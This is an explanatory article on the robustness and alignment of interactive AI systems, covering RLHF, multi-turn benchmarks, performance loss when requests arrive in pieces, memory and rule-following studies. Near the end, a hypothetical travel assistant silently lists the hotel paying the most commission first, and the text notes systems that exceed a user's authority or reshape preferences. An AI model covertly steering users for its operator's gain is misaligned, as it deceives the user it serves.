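# Robustness and human alignment of interactive AI systems

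## Interactive AI systems and how they are usually trained and tested

An interactive AI system exchanges messages or actions with a person repeatedly, so that earlier exchanges affect later ones. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding agents that work on a programmer's files, and personal assistants that retain information from week to week. Nearly all of them now run on a large language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Robustness is how well such a system maintains its behaviour across different users and across conversations that vary in course and length. Alignment is, roughly, whether the system acts as the user intends and in a way that serves them. Developers are fairly good at improving and measuring single replies, but their usual methods only partly cover long exchanges, because of how the systems work and how companies train and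 test them.

### What happens in an exchange

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni et al., 2025) describes the use of any computer system as a short cycle in which the user gives input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the output and decides what to do next. A word processor user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas the user of an AI system describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system. The paper's example request, "Write me a TODO app", is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to do the task correctly, in this case the programming language, the platform and the features.

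A turn is one message from the user together with the system's reply. The model keeps nothing between turns, so the surrounding software sends it the conversation again each time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes how a template labels each message by role (the developer's standing instructions, the user or the assistant) and joins the messages into one long sequence, which the model then continues. Each new turn is added to this sequence, so a wrong date in the third reply is still in the input when the model generates the fourth.

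The context window is all the text the model can draw on when it generates a reply, including the reply itself. According to *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, several Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Long conversations can still fill the window. The software can then replace the early part with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages. Accuracy and recall also fall as the window fills, so a detail from early in the conversation may have no effect on the answer even if it is still in the window.

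A coding agent fills its context window largely through its own actions. Its developers give it tools, which are programs it can call to read a file, run a test or search the web. The model generates a request, and the software executes it and adds the result to the context. The agent may take dozens of these steps between messages from the programmer, and each step depends on what the last one returned.

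Memory, in these products, is information that the software stores outside the conversation and loads into later ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a file of notes from previous sessions, such as build commands, patterns in the code, and mistakes to avoid. It starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever limit comes first. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, written mostly when a user asked for one. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it built a new system on that process. The new system also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. In OpenAI's example of the older problem, a user who has returned home to California asks for take-out that is still open and receives a list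 of restaurants in Singapore. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT still does not retain every detail of past chats, and it advises users to explicitly save anything they want it to always take into account.

### Training on human judgements

After its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, a language model simply continues the text it is given. If asked for the capital of France, it may produce more questions about capitals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did the most to turn such models into usable assistants. It trains a system to produce outputs that score highly under a model of human judgement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that OpenAI later used, with small changes, for ChatGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate replies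 that people had written to about 13,000 prompts, then applied RLHF in three steps.

**Collecting comparisons.** A team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. Ranking four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The dataset covered some 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were usually judging replies to somebody else's request. OpenAI told them to infer what the writer wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading could differ from what the user meant. Skipping unclear prompts also removed some of the cases in which a good assistant would have to ask what the user meant.

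**Fitting a reward model.** The comparisons train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two replies have equal scores, the network predicts a 50% chance that a contractor will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring reply to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices the contractors made. These choices are noisy even for single replies. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data was not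 used in training about 70% of the time.

**Training the policy.** The policy is the rule, learned in training, by which a system chooses its next action from what it has seen. Here it is the language model itself. It generates a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that score well. A penalty for moving far from the starting model discourages it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Leaving the penalty aside, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, write the goal as

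$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big].$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected learned reward $\hat r$ of output $y$ given input $x$, where $x$ comes from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

The method worked very well as measured by human preference, which it was designed to improve. Contractors preferred the largest resulting model to the GPT-3 model it was trained from in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself.

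The formula contains only one input and one output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next. Lambert's example is a thermostat, which turns on the heater and then measures a warmer room. In standard RLHF, the episode ends once the system receives a score for its reply, and the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of what the reply was.

This training does include conversations, since $x$ may be a long transcript. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method. In a ten-turn dialogue, for example, everything up to the tenth user message is treated as fixed context, and only the tenth reply is optimised. The model learns to answer well at that point, but the training does not reward it for asking a clarifying question in turn two that would have made turns three to ten unnecessary.

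Chen and colleagues identify three assumptions in the formula: that preferences are static, that alignment is a property of individual outputs, and that reward depends on what the model produces rather than on what the person and the model achieve together. They call the general approach static alignment and would replace its objective with one defined over whole interactions, though they acknowledge that the formula has been productive. The assumptions are simplifications that make training tractable, and few developers would defend them as a description of people.

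RLHF is also no longer the only component of the training that follows the first stage. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert places it alongside methods that reward a model for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. These methods have greatly improved reasoning models and coding agents. A test suite can score a long chain of actions, but it does not include a person whose plans or trust change along the way.

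### Testing on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets developers compare models. *RankJudge* (2026) cites two well-known benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems), as typical of the single-turn tests that long dominated the field. A single-turn test gives the model the whole request in one message, while a multi-turn test spreads it over several. Each task in MMLU and GSM8K is self-contained and has a known answer.

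Single-turn tests are practical because every model gets the same input, a program can mark thousands of answers cheaply, and another laboratory can repeat the result. Conversation makes all of that harder. If a user could respond in any of five ways at each of ten points, there would be nearly ten million possible conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) identifies this rapid growth in possibilities and the lack of a clear correct answer as obstacles to testing. Testers often resort to a second language model as judge, but how far such judges can be trusted is an open question.

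*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) shows with an invented example how a score for correctness can miss whether an assistant's replies help the user. A beginner asks why a piece of code plays no sound. One assistant answers that variables must be consistent across a program, and another tells the beginner to check that two particular names match. The beginner then writes that they do not understand how to fix it. The first assistant restates its principle, while the second explains which line to find and what to compare it with, and adds that one missing letter is enough to stop the sound. All four replies are technically correct, so a judge looking for errors could rate the two assistants alike. Ding and Tan did not measure how often judges make this mistake.

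The number of multi-turn benchmarks is growing, but many rely on a script. The model under test receives a recorded conversation and writes only the last reply. This keeps the comparison controlled, but *One Battle After Another* (2025) objects that it removes the influence the model's earlier replies would have had on the dialogue. *TurnFlow* (2026) raises the same objection to recorded users. A model that would have confused the user in turn two still starts turn six with a user who is not confused, because the earlier replies were someone else's. One remedy is a user simulator, a program that plays the user and responds to the model's own replies.

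Another gap is that few benchmark tasks involve users who are still deciding what they want. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) points out that existing multi-turn benchmarks mostly use well-defined tasks in which only the opening instruction is incomplete. In these tasks, the user already knows what they want but hasn't fully stated it.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) observes that the standard training methods target the model and that the dominant tests score its outputs. Both training and testing can therefore miss a fault that shows up only across turns.

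### Inputs that the system helps to create

Machine-learning methods usually assume that a system will meet the same sort of data in use as it met in training. Distribution shift occurs when this assumption fails because the mix of cases changes or the right response to a given case does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction system trained on summer data that then encounters snowy roads. They contrast this change, which the system did not cause, with auto-induced shift, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. For example, a news recommender that favours inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, leaving an audience that differs from the one it learned from. Auto-induced shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer,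 as intended.

The same idea appears in research on prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a bank whose model rates a customer as risky. The bank then charges the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add that real shifts usually combine the model's influence with changes that have other causes.

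A system that talks to people causes part of its own distribution shift, because its replies become part of the input for later replies. Gao and colleagues note that the usual training uses conversation histories in which another model, or an earlier version of the same one, wrote the assistant's side. In use, the history contains the current model's replies, including its habits and errors. Gao and colleagues attribute two weaknesses reported by other researchers to this change in inputs, called covariate shift. Models struggle to ask for missing information and to correct their own mistakes.

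The other half comes from the person, who reacts to what the assistant does. Chen and colleagues imagine a developer who at first accepts an assistant's code quickly, then runs into errors and starts asking for explanations and checking results. As the assistant proves reliable again, the developer checks less. The developer's requests at each stage depend on what the assistant did in the previous one. A dataset of prompts collected beforehand does not contain this developer's reactions to this assistant.

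### A family trip

In an invented example that combines these pieces, Elena is planning two weeks in Sicily for herself, her husband, their two children and her father. Over several weeks, she keeps returning to an assistant that has memory and can search for flights and make bookings.

In the first week, a user asks an AI assistant for a travel itinerary and gives a budget of €7,000. She does not mention that her father cannot manage stairs, because it does not occur to her that it matters yet. In the second week, a repair bill arrives and she cuts the budget to €5,000 in a message mostly about beaches. In the third, she wants a flight with a 45-minute connection in Rome, and the assistant advises against it. She replies rather sharply that she has done it before, and they go back and forth. By the fourth week, the suggestions have been reliable enough that she approves hotels from her phone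 without opening the listings.

A contractor comparing two replies to one of Elena's messages could probably pick the better one. But the contractor would not learn from the fourth week's hotel request alone that the budget had changed, that Elena had stopped checking, or that a third-floor room without a lift would spoil the trip for her father. Some of this information is in the transcript, and some may be in a stored memory that is now out of date, but Elena has never mentioned the problem with stairs.

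To keep working as the exchange unfolds, the system has to apply Elena's €5,000 budget to a hotel search two weeks after she mentioned it, even if the saved note still lists €7,000. To serve her throughout, it also has to find out about the stairs before she pays for the rooms, and base its advice about Rome on the flight times rather than on how annoyed she is.

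## Robustness when a task unfolds over many turns

A claim that an assistant is robust means little unless it names the conditions the assistant withstands. Planning Elena's trip to Sicily involved four such conditions. Her requirements arrived in pieces over several weeks. The assistant's earlier replies and saved notes, including any mistakes, stayed in its input. She changed her mind about the budget. By the fourth week, many messages separated the new budget from the hotel search that depended on it. A system is robust to one of these conditions to the extent that its results hold up when the condition varies but the final task and the information needed to do it stay the same. Testing robustness therefore requires comparing results, for example when the same request is given in one message and in six.

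Robustness in this sense differs from average accuracy. An assistant that solves 60% of tasks however the user presents them is perfectly robust. One whose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% when the request comes in pieces is less robust, but it solves more tasks either way. Robustness also differs from resistance to attack, because the users in the experiments below want the task done and are not deliberately searching for inputs that make the system misbehave.

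### Good runs and bad runs

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two conversations that start identically can end differently. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, therefore ran each test conversation ten times. They score every run from 0 to 100 and compute three quantities from the scores $S_1,\dots,S_N$:

$$\bar P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i,\qquad A^{90}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U^{90}_{10}=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

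The study computes three metrics for each task and then averages them over tasks. The first is mean performance. The second, aptitude ($A^{90}$), is roughly the model's score on a good run, and the third, unreliability ($U^{90}_{10}$), is the gap between a good run and a bad one.

Models with the same average score can behave very differently. In an invented example from the paper, a model attempts ten tasks ten times each and succeeds in 60 of the 100 runs. If it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of the tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. A user can learn which tasks to avoid in the first case, but in the second cannot tell whether a given attempt will work, although trying again often helps.

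Unreliability is a coarse measure when a run can only be right or wrong, as in four of the study's six kinds of task. Suppose nine of ten runs succeed. Under linear interpolation, a common way of computing percentiles, the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. Those scores are 0 and 100, so the 10th percentile is 90 and unreliability is 10. With eight successes, the two lowest scores are both 0, so the 10th percentile is 0 and unreliability is 100. It stays at 100 down to two successes. Averaged over many such tasks, unreliability mostly reflects the number of tasks on which a model both succeeds and fails more than once, and is a poor guide to how often the model fails on them.

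Errors that are rare on any single turn can become likely over a long conversation. If a system handles each turn correctly with probability $r$, errors at different turns are independent, and no error is repaired, the chance of completing $n$ turns without an error is $r^n$. At 98% per turn, $0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$, so about a third of 20-turn conversations would contain an error. In real conversations, errors are not independent, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely, and some are repaired, because users and automatic tests catch them in time. The calculation also assumes that every turn is equally risky, but the risk varies from turn to turn.

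### The same task in pieces

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks and split each one into short messages, which they call shards. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the hourly rate, the melting rate and the target. The right answer is five hours, since eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving Jay with 12 more. A model that answers before receiving the message about melting will probably give three hours.

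A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It held all the pieces, revealed at most one per turn, and chose the piece that best fitted the assistant's last reply, so the assistant could get a useful answer by asking a good clarifying question. The simulation scored every answer the assistant attempted and kept the best score. Each conversation ended when an answer was correct or no pieces remained. This scoring favours the split version, because the assistant gets several attempts there but only one when it sees the whole request at once. A manual check found that simulator errors affected the validity of about 2% of conversations.

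The researchers tested each model in three main conditions: the original instruction, the pieces joined into one bulleted message, and the pieces spread over several turns. The joined version is a control, because scores would fall there too if splitting and rewording had lost information. Scores on the joined version averaged 95.1% of those on the original, partly because the researchers had discarded instructions on which models did much worse when the pieces were joined. The experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, maths problems, table captions and summaries of documents. It produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

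Performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces of a task were spread over several turns. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but they had far more bad runs. Aptitude fell by only about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. Stronger models lost about as large a share of their score as weaker ones. Two models built to reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

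The 39% is a relative loss. To calculate it, the paper divides each model's multi-turn score on each task by its full-instruction score, then averages these ratios over the tasks. GPT-4.1, for instance, kept 49% of its score on database queries, 77% on maths and 62% on average over all tasks. The 15 models kept a mean of 61%, hence the loss of 39%. The paper's introduction also reports a 25-point fall, from 90% to 65%. In its results table, the plain average of the scores falls by a similar amount but at much lower levels, from about 67 to about 40.

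Splitting a request even once made the models less reliable. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions and two models, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with everything in one message to 49 with two messages and 71 with eight. Making the models' word choice nearly deterministic did not solve the problem. It cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions from about 18 to 3, but left it at around 30 in the multi-turn version. Some randomness remains even at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

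The loss does not occur in every task that takes several turns. Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and found no clear decline. The models could add each new pair of sentences to the end of the translation, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The study did not cover creative writing or languages other than English, apart from the German source text in the translation test. Its simulated users always stated the goal first and eventually supplied every detail, and the researchers expect larger losses with real people.

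Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests in 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. The largest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) tested a mix of older and newer models on the same six kinds of task and found losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on full instructions but lost more than Luna when the information arrived in pieces. None of these experiments covers models released since autumn 2026.

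### The model's own earlier replies

Laban and colleagues looked through their conversation logs for reasons and proposed four. Models answer before they have all the information. They then build on their wrong attempts instead of starting again, so even their correct Python programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction. They also neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at turn eight, 20% of citations went to documents supplied in that turn, but only 8% each to documents from turns two and three. Finally, they write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the longest replies scored worst.

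The evidence for the first cause is that, in code and maths, conversations averaged 31 points when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, compared with 64 when it first did so in the last fifth. But the simulation stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so a successful first attempt could count as late simply because it ended the conversation. Patterns in logs are not enough to establish how much of the loss each habit causes.

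Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final one. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote its final reply again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average over 2,973 conversations with five models, though they should have risen consistently if a model's own earlier text were simply harmful.

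That small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks marked right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores for calling software tools rose by 22 points, while scores for writing code fell by 13, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful to work from. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points overall.

In a finer-grained test, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one edit improved the result. This figure overstates the effect, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and some retries succeed by luck. For a fairer comparison, they reran 40 conversations with and without the edits, using one small model, Qwen3-14B. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average. Of 219 individual edits, 57 helped, 35 did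 harm and the rest made no difference. How recent a reply was did not predict whether removing it would help, so an assistant cannot solve the problem just by dropping its oldest or newest replies.

### Requests that change or grow

In Laban's experiment, the user always wanted the same thing and revealed it gradually. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* adds users who change their minds. The method starts with a benchmark question that has a known answer, and a language model generates a plausible conversation leading up to it. The user's last message completes the original question, so the benchmark's own scoring still applies. Earlier in the conversation, the user can reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant.

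In the main test, each kind of change happened twice over as many as seven turns. These are the results for four of the nine models, as the percentage of tasks solved from a single message and then after the changes:

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
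| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The maths problems are at primary-school level, and all nine models solved at least 95% of them when the request came in a single message. Their scores fell by 16% to 23% when the request changed during the conversation.

The coding results are harder to interpret. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero with a limit of 100 tool calls per turn. The paper attributes these scores to agents using up this budget or running out of time. They spent most of their calls searching and reading files, and fewer than 4% running code. A zero therefore shows that an agent managed its budget badly under these limits, which would matter to a paying user, but it doesn't show that the agent was incapable of the repair. DeepSeek V3.2's score stayed at 76%, but the experimenters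 had doubled its limit to 200 calls per turn because it tended to reach the cap. GPT 5.5's six-point loss amounts to only three of the 50 coding tasks.

Switching tasks lowered maths scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details, 97.0% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. In web research, revealing details alone lowered its score from 65% to 46%, a larger drop than the full mixture of changes caused. On maths problems that arrive in pieces, newer models seem to do much better than those in Laban's original study, where GPT-4.1 lost 21 points. However, GPT 5.5 received its details over three messages, whereas Laban's simulated user could reveal only one fact at a time.

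Switches are difficult partly because it is harder to work out what the user now wants. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the current request after each turn, it was right 98% of the time after two revealed details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches.

Programmers often make a different kind of change, adding requirements to code that must keep working. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 small Python tasks, each with seven follow-up requests. The requests were to reject invalid input, accept numbers written as text, store results for reuse, add a function, reorganise the program, keep a log and make the code faster. After every turn, the researchers reran the original task's tests to detect regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

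All six models passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. GPT-4o fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, DeepSeek-V3 from 87.6% to 75.8%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 76.1% to 31.6%. Depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had worked at first in 40% to 73% of tasks. The models are older and the programs short, so the size of these drops may not carry over to current coding agents working on large projects. The tests also covered only the original behaviour, so a model that ignored every follow-up request would have kept its score.

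GPT-4o lost about 14 points over the first two follow-ups, which concerned invalid input and numbers written as text, and only one more over the next four. The calculation with a constant 98% would instead give an even decline. Ma and colleagues classified 384 failures by hand. In 56%, new code conflicted with old requirements, most often because a new safety check rejected input the original task allowed. Forgetting an earlier requirement accounted for 21%.

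### Length and remembered rules

Elena's assistant had to keep to her budget for two weeks. In short conversations, the number of intervening messages has little effect on its own. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of maths problems after a four-turn conversation with three changes. With three more turns in which the user repeated an earlier message, it solved 87.5%. With three further changes instead, it solved 82.0%.

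Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested longer conversations in which the user sets a standing rule, chats about related matters without repeating it, and then makes a request to which the rule applies. In one example, the rule is never to recommend a product costing more than $50. Eight turns later, GPT-5.4 recommends headphones for $349.

A model that fails in this way may have lost the rule, or it may still have the rule but not apply it. To tell these apart, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation at the test point. In one copy the user made the next request, and in the other the user asked the model to state its current instructions. Seven models produced 79 failures, and in 70 of them the model could state the broken rule in the other copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the pattern holds without it, in 27 of the remaining 32.

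Conversation length made almost no difference up to turn 12. The models met both the rule and the immediate request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Zhu and Yuan have less data after turn 12. In 40 scenarios with three models, scores fell between turn 12 and turn 50 from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. A separate check of six models, excluding Gemini, used only rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance fell from 94.4% at turn 12 to 90.3% at turn 50.

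Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of the rules rather than the length of the conversation. In that last check, the models correctly stated every rule about numbers at turn 50 but broke the rule in five of 24 cases. All five required the model to count something in its own reply, such as the words, which is hard for language models even in a first reply. The decline in GPT-5.4 and Gemini still suggests that models follow rules less reliably over dozens of turns, but the samples are too small to show how fast this happens.

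### Reminders, checks and fresh starts

Repeating information that is scattered across a conversation recovered only part of GPT-4o's lost performance. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on four of their tasks. In the first, called snowball, the user repeated all earlier pieces with each new one. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with the full instruction. In the second, a final message restated everything, told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and asked it to try again. This raised the score to 76.6, which closed about half of the gap. In practice, an assistant can't know which message will be the last, so it would have to guess when to recap. Warning GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, added about one point.

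Even a perfect reminder of what the user wants does not fully restore performance. On database queries, GPT 5.5 scored 80% when it received the task in a single message and 65% after task switches. When the simulator restated exactly what the user currently wanted at every turn, the score after task switches rose to 75%. The simulator took these reminders from its own record of the user's wishes, which no real product has.

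Reminding a model of a rule can help it comply, but the reminder can be out of date. Zhu and Yuan inserted the active rule before each turn, which recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used about 13% more text. A fuller version, which also checked each reply and allowed two retries, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance at turn 12 from 54% to 78.4%. But when the user had changed or withdrawn the rule and the reminder still contained the old one, the models followed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases, compared with one case when there was no reminder. Updating the reminder eliminated the problem. If Elena's assistant repeated an outdated budget of €7,000 before every reply, it would probably do worse than an assistant that had no saved budget and read her messages.

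Programmers have a stronger remedy because they can run tests. Ma and colleagues reran the original tests after each turn. If fewer passed than before, the model received the last working version of the program and one more chance to make the change. DeepSeek-V3 finished at 87.9% with this check, compared with 75.8% without it and 80.1% with a recap of earlier requirements. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.6% to 47.3% with the check, but only to 35.8% with the recap. Combining the two methods was no better than using the check alone. This fits the finding that most failures were conflicts, since repeating a requirement does not reveal that new code has broken that requirement.

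The figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the check used the same tests that determined the final score and DeepSeek-V3 happened to start that run 3.5 points higher. Llama had no such head start and still gained almost 16 points, so the benefit is real, at least where good tests exist. Few tasks outside programming have such tests; for example, no test would have shown Elena's assistant that a hotel without a lift was wrong for her father.

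Ordinary users have a simpler option, which Laban and colleagues recommend. They can ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have said so far, then take the result to a new conversation. This puts scattered requirements into one message and leaves the assistant's wrong attempts behind. The near-normal scores in the joined condition support this advice. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that when earlier replies contain useful work, such as a partly finished program, the user should carry that over too.

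### Communication or capability

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that these failures occur mainly because models misread what users mean, even though they can do the tasks. On their account, people write short, ambiguous messages in their own style, and a model trained to please the average user fills the gaps with what an average user would want. They see early guessing as a reasonable result of training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. The model may also take the user's next message as approval of its guess, even if that user would have explicitly confirmed a correct guess.

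They express the argument as a decomposition. Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $I$ what the user wants, and $R$ the reply:

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_{I}P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C).$$

The factor $P(I\mid C)$ measures how well the model infers the request, and $P(R\mid I)$ how well it carries out the inferred request. Liu and colleagues argue that $P(R\mid I)$ stays stable during a conversation while $P(I\mid C)$ falls, because users leave out information that no model can recover from the text. On this view, larger models only get better at guessing what the average user wants. As evidence, they cite a nearly constant relative degradation of about 60% in Laban's data across models of very different strength. That figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept, since the average loss was 39%. The share kept also varied between models, from about 50% to 66%.

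Liu and colleagues address this by placing a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete instruction, which the assistant then carries out. The mediator follows written guidelines on how the user tends to communicate. Another model derives these guidelines by comparing failed conversations with successful requests for the same tasks. The method requires no retraining. Liu and colleagues report that the mediator recovers much of the lost performance in several models, including GPT-5.2.

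The joined condition in Laban's study supports part of this view. The same models did nearly as well as usual when they received the same facts in one message, so they had not lost the ability to solve the problems. But the study also counts against the claim that the information is missing, because by the end of a full conversation the user has supplied every fact needed for the answer. The recap contained no new facts about the task, yet it recovered about half of the lost performance, so the model had failed to combine facts it already had.

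Other experiments conflict with the decomposition's assumption that once a model has identified the request, the rest of the conversation no longer affects the reply. GPT 5.5 fell short of its single-message score even when the simulation told it exactly what the user wanted. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models stated rules and then broke them. Li and colleagues changed many results by editing only the assistant's side of the conversation. Using information from several turns, and discarding what no longer applies, is better understood as a capability that single-turn tests do not measure. The modest improvement in the 2026 rerun suggests that this capability can grow as models develop, and later work trains for it directly.

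A mediator may still be useful. It is also a language model, so if it succeeds, the same kind of system can work out the request when that is its only task and it has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. The communication account is most convincing near the start of a conversation, before the user has mentioned the melting snowballs or the father who cannot manage stairs. The missing fact is then absent from the text, so the assistant can only guess or ask.

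## Alignment as a property of the whole interaction

An interactive system is aligned with its user to the extent that, over the whole exchange, it works towards what the user intends and would still want if well informed, stays within the authority the user has given it, and leaves the user able to check and correct what it does. A system can understand a request correctly and still exceed that authority or leave the user unable to notice a mistake. Because the definition covers the whole exchange, no single reply can establish that a system meets it.

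The definition applies to a system in use as well as the model inside it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* describes two hypothetical medical tools built on the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Although the model is identical, a patient who hasn't mentioned an allergy is safer with the second tool.

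### Obedience, satisfaction and robustness

An obedient system does what the latest instruction literally asks. Terry and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of other things a system could be aligned with: intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. In the Sicily example, Elena instructs the assistant to book the flight with a 45-minute connection in Rome. She intends to reach Sicily that evening, and it is in her interest not to spend the night in an airport with two children and her father. An obedient assistant would book the flight at once, whereas an aligned one would first tell her how tight the connection is, then book it if she still wants it, because the decision is hers.

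Satisfaction is how pleased users are, usually at the moment they are asked. By the fourth week, Elena would give the assistant a high rating even though the third-floor room would still be wrong for her father. Companies also track clicks, retention and completed tasks, which show whether a product meets the company's goals but not whether its users could have checked an answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that people partly form their preferences while using a system. A user may therefore be satisfied because the system changed what they wanted.

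An AI system can have either robustness or alignment without the other. Suppose a travel company's assistant always applies Elena's €5,000 limit correctly, whether she states it in one message or mentions it two weeks before the search. If it also always lists the hotel that pays the company the most commission first, without telling her, it is robust but misaligned.

A rival assistant has no such bias. It asks in the first week whether anyone in the family has trouble walking, and it never pays for anything without checking. After forty messages, however, it sometimes goes back to the old €7,000 budget and occasionally loses its note about the stairs, so it is aligned but fragile. If it loses the note before booking, Elena's father may end up on the same third floor, and the outcome alone would not show which fault was responsible. The two faults need different remedies, because a better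 memory would fix the rival but only make the first assistant more effective at selling commission hotels.

### What the person and the system need to agree on

Terry and colleagues divide alignment with a user into three objectives, one each for the user's request, the system's action and the user's judgement of the result.

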